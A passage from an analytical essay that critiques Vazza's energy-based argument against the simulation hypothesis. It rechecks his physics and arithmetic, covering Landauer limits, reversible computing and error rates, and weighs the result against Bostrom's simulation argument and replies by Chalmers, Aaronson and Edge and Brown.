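The collision involves short distances, but they are far longer than the wavelength. When a neutrino of 10^17 electronvolts hits a proton or neutron at rest, the energy available in the collision is about 14 trillion electronvolts, according to *Exploring ultra-high energy neutrino experiments through the lens of the transport equation* (2025). The Large Hadron Collider reaches the same energy, an energy that Vazza associates with a distance of 10^-16 centimetres. *Problems with Ultrahigh-energy Neutrino Interactions*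 (2014) finds that most such collisions transfer a momentum close to the mass of the W boson, the particle that carries the force involved. That momentum corresponds to a distance of about 2.5 × 10^-16 centimetres, about 200,000 times the wavelength Vazza uses.

### A slow run and an expensive run

Even if all of Vazza's figures for the low-resolution Earth simulation were right, its slowness would not rule it out. Simulated people could not notice even a million years passing outside between one simulated second and the next, because their clocks and thoughts slow down with the simulation.

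The simulators might not mind the long computing times either. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that an advanced civilisation could run as software with a variable clock speed, or hibernate, and would then count only the waiting time it experienced. Vazza calls his computing times "absurdly long", but he gives no physical reason why the simulation has to keep up with real time. The hardware would have to last, but he estimates that the black hole doing the computing would take 10^35 seconds to evaporate, which is long enough to simulate about a trillion years even at the slower of his two speeds.

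Energy could be an obstacle, because running the simulation slowly doesn't automatically reduce the energy it needs. One simulated second takes 1.65 × 10^51 bits times 2.4 × 10^31 steps, or about 4 × 10^82 operations. If each operation uses the Landauer limit at the black hole's temperature of 1.4 × 10^5 kelvin, the total is 5 × 10^71 erg per simulated second, equivalent to the mass of 3 × 10^17 Suns, or more than 200,000 Milky Ways. (Vazza's lowest power for a real-time run is 20 times higher, apparently because he rounded up the speed-up required.) Releasing the heat at 2.7 kelvin would reduce the energy to the equivalent of about four Milky Ways per simulated second, which is still far too much.

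These totals assume that every operation erases a bit. If that is right, Vazza's verdict stands however patient the simulators are.

### Reversible computing

Vazza defends this assumption only in a footnote, on the grounds that operations such as AND and the correction of errors both require erasure.

Vazza is wrong about AND. Lloyd, whom the footnote cites, describes a reversible operation that can compute it. The operation takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two, and because those two are preserved, different inputs never produce the same output. Longer computations can accumulate intermediate results, but Sandberg and colleagues describe the standard remedy, which is to copy the answer and then run the computation backwards to clear the workspace.

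A simulation of physics may need less of this extra bookkeeping than most programs. The basic laws never merge two states into one, so a machine that follows them exactly can replace each state with the next without erasing anything. Coarse approximations usually merge states and would need the bookkeeping. In either case, it does not follow that the machine must dissipate the encoding energy again at every step, as Vazza claims. Preparing blank memory takes that much energy once, which for the low-resolution Earth equals two minutes of sunlight.

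The need for error correction is a better objection. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, dispute Sandberg and colleagues' claim that a civilisation should wait for a colder universe before erasing its errors, but both groups accept that errors must eventually be erased. The energy required is the Landauer limit for each faulty bit, so it depends on the number of errors, not the number of operations. At 2.7 kelvin, each simulated second would require the energy equivalent of a little over half the Sun's mass if one in 10^13 operations failed, and about a year of the Sun's energy output if one in 10^26 did.

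Nobody knows whether a machine could achieve such error rates at speeds near those Vazza considers. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the error rate in stored data can be very low, because thermal errors fall exponentially as the energy barrier protecting each bit rises. But Lloyd calculates that his one-kilogram computer, running at full speed, would have to keep errors below one in 10^10 operations to avoid overheating, and would even then use energy equivalent to its own mass every nanosecond. He concludes that such machines would have to run below the maximum speed physics allows. A black hole seems an especially poor choice, since errors could leave it only in its Hawking radiation, which is extremely faint for a hole as heavy as the one Vazza proposes.

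Running a simulation slowly can also reduce the heat it gives off. Earley (2022) proved in *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* that a reversible computer in contact with its surroundings must give off some heat, but that the minimum per operation is proportional to the computer's speed. A run that takes ten times as long can therefore give off a tenth as much heat. Simulators can accept the delay if their subjects cannot notice it, although Earley's result is a lower bound and a real machine might not come close to it.

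Cannon (2025), in *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation*, also objects that error correction may use much less energy with reversible computing, but he gives no error rate and says he has not carefully reviewed Vazza's maths. Without an error rate, the energy argument is incomplete. It rules out simulators who erase a bit at every operation, but Vazza would have to show that errors are too frequent to rule out simulators who compute reversibly, and he doesn't try to.

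### A heavier computer

Vazza also fixes the computer's mass at that of the lightest black hole that can store the data. Lloyd's limit is proportional to energy, so a heavier computer can perform more operations per second. Vazza's reply about parallel processors therefore holds only for a given mass.

A machine performing 4 × 10^82 operations per second would need to contain about 6.6 × 10^55 erg, the energy in 37 solar masses, but would not need to use it up. Black holes of this mass exist, and Vazza mentions mergers between them in his paper.

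Signal delays may still prevent the simulation from running in real time. In one of Vazza's time steps, light travels one neutrino wavelength. A machine of 37 solar masses must have a radius of at least about 110 kilometres to avoid collapsing into a black hole, and 1.65 × 10^51 bits spread through that volume would be about 10^-10 centimetres apart. If every bit had to receive a signal from its neighbours at every step, one simulated second would take around 4,000 years, though the simulation could run much faster if most steps required no signal.

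Gravity may also impose a tighter limit on computing speed than Lloyd's. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives a limit a thousand times stricter for a one-kilogram computer working in parallel. Dividing the job among such computers would raise the required mass to nearly 40,000 solar masses, still far less than the mass of a galaxy.

### Slips in the arithmetic

Vazza's paper contains several apparent errors of calculation or transcription. Most do no damage.

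| Quantity | In the paper | Recalculated | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding energy relative to the energy an object contains | Grows with the object's energy | Grows with its radius | The 25-proton threshold is wrong; the three estimates don't use it |
| Radius of the visible universe, in the summary table | 4.47 × 10^31 cm | 4.4 × 10^28 cm | None; the estimates use the right value |
| Bits a black hole can hold | GM²/ħc | 18 times more | The storage black hole could be four times lighter |
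| Radius of the computer for the full-resolution Earth | 4.95 × 10^9 cm | 4.2 × 10^10 cm | Wider than Jupiter, not narrower; his later half light year fits the larger value |
| Temperature of matter falling into a black hole | 10^7 K | 7 × 10^12 K from the formula as printed | Discussed below |
| Computing time of 4.2 × 10^13 s | 14 million years | 1.3 million years | Ten times shorter, still very slow |
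| Power with the longer time step | 10^44 to 10^47 erg/s | 2 × 10^56 to 9 × 10^59 erg/s | Discussed below |

Vazza wrongly uses the temperature of infalling gas to set the computing speed, when Lloyd's limit depends on the energy of the computer itself. At 7 × 10^12 kelvin, his method would produce a simulated second in about two years. For a black hole of 4.4 × 10^-13 solar masses, the limit allows 4.8 × 10^68 operations per second, and even Vazza's figure for 10^7 kelvin is twice that. Applying the limit directly gives 2.7 million years per simulated second, so his delay at 10^7 kelvin is about right for a computer of this mass.

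The error in the power matters more, because it led Vazza to judge the version with longer time steps "not entirely impossible". He seems to have scaled the power down in proportion to the number of steps, which is correct only if the machine also runs slower by the same factor and so saves no time. At the speeds he reports for this version, his formula gives at least 2 × 10^56 erg per second. If every operation erases a bit, the black hole would have to dissipate the energy equivalent of its entire mass about 200 trillion times a second.

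## Whether a simulation has to compute the physics, and what follows for Bostrom's argument

All of Vazza's estimates, corrected or not, are for a machine that computes physics throughout a planet or a universe, whether or not anyone is looking. Bostrom never proposed such a machine. In 2003 he called simulating the whole universe at the quantum level "obviously infeasible" unless someone discovers radically new physics. He required only that the simulated people, going about their lives in normal human ways, notice no irregularities. Under that requirement, simulators could treat different parts of the world differently:

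- They could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior.
- They could store stars and galaxies in highly compressed form, with only the properties that people can observe from Earth or from spacecraft.
- They might have to simulate large objects in inhabited places continuously.
- They could fill in microscopic detail when someone looks, for instance through an electron microscope.

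Bostrom made an exception for devices that people design to exploit unobserved microscopic phenomena and whose results they can check. His main example is a computer, whose output will be wrong if its transistors don't work correctly, even if nobody ever looks at them. The simulation may therefore have to represent computers down to their individual logic elements. Bostrom thought this would not be a problem, because the combined power of all the computers people had built was negligible by posthuman standards.

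In question 6 of his FAQ, Bostrom writes that critiques which assume a fully comprehensive simulation "miss the point", and gives Vazza's paper as the example. Video games already draw only what a player can see, and some generate new terrain as the player reaches it. He expects superintelligent AI to take such techniques to an extreme, inventing details as needed and patching up inconsistencies. Since the observers' brains are part of the program, the simulators could read every sensory neuron and predict where someone will look. If a person still noticed a discrepancy, the simulators could edit that person's brain, or return to a save point and run the episode again. Bostrom adds that our brains produce dreams that convince the dreamer, but this is weak support because dreamers rarely check anything.

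His remaining reason is that a simulated person should expect to be in a simplified simulation. Even if some base universe could run complete simulations, the same computing power could run vastly more simplified ones.

### What each estimate counts

In 2003, Bostrom estimated the computation needed to simulate every human brain in history. He multiplied 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain, and gave the total as 10^33 to 10^36 operations. The product is 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37, fifteen times more at each end. The error makes little difference to his argument, because his planet-mass computer performs 10^42 operations per second and could still simulate the entire mental history of humankind in at most 15 millionths of a second.

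Simulating one second of Vazza's low-resolution Earth takes about 4 × 10^82 operations. By Bostrom's method, the same number of operations would be enough to simulate more than 10^45 complete mental histories of humankind. Heat is no obstacle to Bostrom's kind of simulation either. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the Landauer limit implies that simulating all of human mental history would release at least about 4 × 10^16 joules of heat, which is as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in a quarter of a second.

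But the two figures measure different things. Bostrom argued that simulating brains would probably take the most computation and that sensory input would add little, since a person's senses deliver at most about 10^8 bits per second. That figure covers delivering sights and sounds to the brain, but not the computation needed to work out what the environment should look and sound like, which he did not estimate.

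Bostrom's argument can tolerate a simulation that needs a lot of computing. In a million years, one planet-mass computer performs about 3 × 10^55 operations. Even if the environment took 10^18 times as much computing as the brains, the machine could simulate all of human history in that time. Spread over 200,000 years of human history, those operations come to about 5 × 10^42 per simulated second.

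That is still far too little to simulate the Earth atom by atom. Updating each of the planet's 10^50 atoms once every femtosecond (10^-15 seconds, a typical step in simulations of molecules) would take 10^65 operations per simulated second. Updating only the atoms in the bodies of the eight billion people alive today would take about 6 × 10^52. Bostrom's argument therefore needs shortcuts at scales much larger than any that neutrinos probe, even if all of Vazza's figures are wrong.

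### Press coverage, critics and Vazza's reply

Some of the press treated Vazza's paper as a refutation of the simulation hypothesis, including BroBible in *Astrophysicist Rules Out Popular Theory*. Felton (2025), in *New Study Rules Out Popular Version Of The Simulation Hypothesis*, wrote that "it looks like we're in base reality", but allowed for simulators in a universe where energy is plentiful. He also suggested that if the paper rules anything out, it is the ancestor simulation. This is nearly the reverse of the truth, because an ancestor simulation in Bostrom's sense can leave out most of the physics that Vazza counts.

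Cannon accepts Vazza's physics but calls the conclusion overstated. He argues that a simulation needs only whatever is sufficient for consistent and convincing experience, and that nobody knows how little that is. The requirement could also be large. He also thinks Vazza underestimates superintelligent engineers, who might enclose stars to collect their light or extract energy from rotating black holes. This would not provide enough energy for the simulations Vazza describes. Enclosing the Sun would yield about 4 × 10^33 erg per second, and Vazza's lowest figure for running the low-resolution Earth in real time is 10^73. Finally, Cannon calls our own world a "proof of concept", since something clearly has the energy to run it, but this assumes that something is running it.

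Eliott Edge and Chad Ashton Brown published a commentary on Vazza's paper in *Frontiers in Physics* in 2026. In their own account of the commentary, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they grant that Vazza's three conclusions are probably correct but say that no simulation theorist would take seriously the idea of simulating the whole universe down to the Planck length. They argue that physicists assume something must compute the whole world all the time because they are trained to build it up from particles. In Bostrom's argument, the simulation has to reproduce experience, so a wall has to be solid when someone walks into it and an electron has to produce its photon when someone checks. The two writers find the same mistake in Michio Kaku, who argued from the number of atoms in a goldfish bowl, and in Sabine Hossenfelder, who pointed out that climate models can't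 resolve weather below about ten kilometres.

Their main criticism is sound, but they overstate it. When they dispute Vazza's reasoning about shared experience, they describe him as requiring Planck-scale computation everywhere, although his third estimate uses a grid nearly a trillion times coarser. They also write that Bostrom's argument "lives or dies on the philosophy of mind, not on astrophysics", but it depends on both, because the number of simulations is enormous only if each one needs little computing power.

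Vazza had anticipated the objection in his conclusions. He wrote that people who share a world need a consistent model of it, and that this "quickly escalates" into a model of the Earth down to very small scales once anyone does physical experiments. Edge and Brown call this an assertion, and he does not support it with a calculation. In his April reply on Mastodon, Vazza (2026) joked that he had been wrong and we might live in a simulation after all, then attributed the dispute to a "clash of scholar cultures" in which both sides could go on saying "you miss the point" forever. He reasonably defends the paper's scope by answering that he tested the versions physics can test, but he thereby concedes that a version he could not test may be true.

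### Faking an experiment

The disagreement is over whether simulators can fake results that independent laboratories cross-check, using less computation than calculating them would take. A commenter signing as Sabine raised the problem on a 2024 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *On whether we're living in a simulation*. The commenter asked how any code could answer observers consistently without simulating the entire universe, and suggested that anyone who knows should tell climate scientists.

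Climate scientists, however, have a harder task than the simulators do, because a climate model has to match a planet that exists independently of it. Whatever storm the simulators' program produces is the storm that happened, and it only has to look right to the people inside.

The philosopher David Chalmers gives a better argument for escalation than Vazza does. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, imagined a simulation of a single city, where travellers vanish at the boundary and come back with false memories. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that those memories have to come from somewhere. If a New Yorker remembers a long video call with a friend in California, the simulators probably needed something close to a full simulation of the friend to produce the friend's half of the conversation. The friend has friends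 too, and the simulation soon includes billions of people. But Bostrom's estimate already covers the mind of everyone who has ever lived, and adding people doesn't require simulating the rock beneath them in finer detail.

Chalmers raises a separate worry about physical detail in *Online Appendices for Reality+*. If nobody watches a bowl of ice melt, a simple model of the water's temperature a day later may be enough, but the simulators need a far more detailed model if a camera records the melting for scientific analysis. A hurricane leaves traces on everything around it, and an analyst could in principle find subtle differences between the effects of a simplified hurricane and a real one.

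To find errors in a simulated hurricane, an analyst has to know what a real one would have done. The analyst can learn this only by computing it, on a computer inside the simulation, or by studying other hurricanes, which come from the same program. The simulators therefore only have to be more accurate than the people checking them, which is a much lower standard than being accurate down to a neutrino's wavelength.

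By this standard, neutrinos are easy to fake. A program can draw each collision at random, as physicists' own neutrino simulations do, and write one set of readings into the detector. Laboratories that reanalyse the event all work from the same stored data. Vazza already allows the simulators to invent data for astronomers, even though astronomers on different continents routinely compare observations of the same object. He therefore needs to explain why invented data would be enough for other telescopes but not for KM3NeT, which is a neutrino telescope.

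Earthquakes are somewhat harder because stations around the world record the same waves, and their records have to agree. A single shared model of the Earth's interior would keep them consistent. At the roughly 100-kilometre resolution Vazza gives for the deep interior, the model would need about a million cells. If seismologists later built better instruments, the simulators would have to add finer structure that still fitted every earlier record. If the new structure conflicted with those records, a save point would help only if someone found the conflict early, since otherwise the simulators might have to rerun decades.

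Simulators can't fake an answer that is hard to find but easy to check. If a simulated mathematician asks a computer for the prime factors of a large number, anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors together. Unless the simulators already know the factors, they have to do the factoring. Edge and Brown cite research suggesting that people take in and act on only about 10 bits per second, and infer that experience probably takes little computing to simulate. But a short answer can take a great deal of computing to find, as with the factors of a 2,048-bit number, which are only about 2,048 bits long in total.

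Of these cases, chemistry may require the most computation. Chemists in different labs can test whether a new drug binds to its target, and some can calculate the answer. The simulators would have to get the quantum chemistry right whenever chemists could detect an error, though only for the substances people were examining closely.

The computing required for such cases grows as the simulated civilisation advances, and would grow fastest if that civilisation began running its own simulations. Bostrom suggests that the simulators could limit the computing power the civilisation uses, or end the simulation. He also suggests that they could edit brains, which could make almost any simulation convincing. But people cannot trust their own reasoning if someone may be editing their brains, so Chalmers treats mind control as a separate sceptical problem that can arise with or without a simulation.

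Vazza's escalation thus looks mistaken for neutrinos and for the Earth's deep interior, on which his low-resolution estimate depends. But nobody has shown that simulating a convincing world takes little more computation than simulating the brains in it. The 2026 preprint *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis ... from a Biological Point of View* proposes a simulation that computes only in response to events and observers, by analogy with the immune system, but it offers no working design within known physics. The real requirement is probably far below 10^82 operations per simulated second, but nobody knows whether it is also below the roughly 10^42 that one planet-mass computer could supply.

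### The effect on the three propositions

Suppose Vazza's conclusion holds for every ancestor simulation, so that even the least demanding convincing one is impossible in a universe like ours. The average number of ancestor simulations per mature civilisation, N, is then zero or close to it, and so is f_sim, the fraction of people who live in simulations. Proposition 3, that we almost certainly live in a simulation, is therefore false. Proposition 2, that hardly any posthuman civilisation runs a significant number of ancestor simulations, is trivially true because none can. Proposition 1 is unaffected, because the resources simulations require have no bearing on whether humankind dies out early. Bostrom's conclusion still holds, since he claimed only that at least one of the three propositions is true.

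This works for the propositions as Bostrom words them, but not for his formula. In the formula, the second possibility is that f_I, the fraction of mature civilisations interested in ancestor simulations, is close to zero. If simulations are impossible, N is zero even if every civilisation is interested. Bostrom excluded this case by assuming that interested civilisations can run enormous numbers of simulations. In the appendices, Chalmers calls the line between Bostrom's assumptions and his propositions "fairly arbitrary" and lists excessive computing requirements as a separate obstacle. He would conclude that either we are in a simulation, or humanlike simulated beings are impossible, or they are possible but few civilisations will create them. A general version of Vazza's result would support the second option.

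If Vazza has ruled out only complete simulations, N barely changes. Suppose every civilisation matures and runs a million simplified simulations and ten complete ones. Removing the ten complete ones lowers f_sim by about one part in a hundred billion, so it is still 99.9999%.

Even if simplified simulations took far more resources to run, Bostrom's argument might not change much. If N fell from a million to a thousand, f_sim would be 99.9%. It would drop below 1% only if N fell to about one simulation for every hundred mature civilisations.

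### Simulators with different physics

The simulation hypothesis could be true even if our physics rules out every ancestor simulation. Vazza's search found that universes with different physical constants could support his low-resolution simulation of Earth, and Bostrom agrees that the base universe might allow vastly more powerful computers than ours does. But if our physics does rule out ancestor simulations, the simulation argument would no longer give a reason to believe the hypothesis.

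Bostrom's answer to an old objection shows why. If we are in a simulation, the objection goes, our evidence about physics and computers may be true only of the simulated world, so we can't use it to reason about the world outside. Bostrom replies with two conditionals:

- If we are in a simulation, the underlying reality permits simulations and contains at least one, and proposition 3 is true.
- If we are not in a simulation, we can take our evidence at face value. It suggests that a mature civilisation could create vast numbers of simulations, and the original reasoning then makes it highly probable that at least one of the three propositions is true.

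We are either in a simulation or not, so Bostrom concludes that one of the three propositions holds. But the first conditional doesn't indicate how likely we are to be in a simulation. Any reason to think it likely has to come from the headcount in the second, which relies on our physics to show that civilisations like ours could run huge numbers of simulations. If they can't run any, there are no simulated people to count. The two conditionals still imply that one of the three propositions holds, with proposition 2 now true if we are not in a simulation, but they no longer make proposition 3 probable.

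The physicist Max Tegmark has argued that our universe's computing resources are irrelevant, since only those of the universe running the simulation matter. Chalmers replies that if our world can support simulations, so can any world that contains it. But if our world can't support simulations, a world containing ours still might. Vazza's result would therefore remove Chalmers's evidence about the simulators' universe without showing that the simulators couldn't simulate us.

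Aaronson reaches a similar conclusion from size alone. Any universe that our descendants simulate has to fit on computers in this one, so it will presumably take fewer bits and operations to describe. By the same reasoning, anyone simulating us lives in a bigger universe than the one we see, and is therefore not our descendant. *We are probably not Sims* also concludes that the two universes would have to differ substantially in size and information content. These arguments apply to detailed simulations. Aaronson acknowledges that his argument doesn't rule out a low-resolution simulation, although he finds the idea "metaphysically confusing".

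If the simulators are not our descendants or anything like them, nobody has a good way to estimate how many there are. Bostrom focused on ancestor simulations because the method is more solid there. He says it is unclear how anyone could estimate the probability that the simulators' world resembles ours, except by speculating about their motives.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would give any such outer world a negligible probability from the start. In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, he compares it to a café full of angels that never interact with ordinary matter, which we cannot rule out but should not take seriously. He holds this view even if most people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and Bostrom and Chalmers disagree with him on that point. For simulators with unknown physics, neither of them has a count of simulated people to use against his view.
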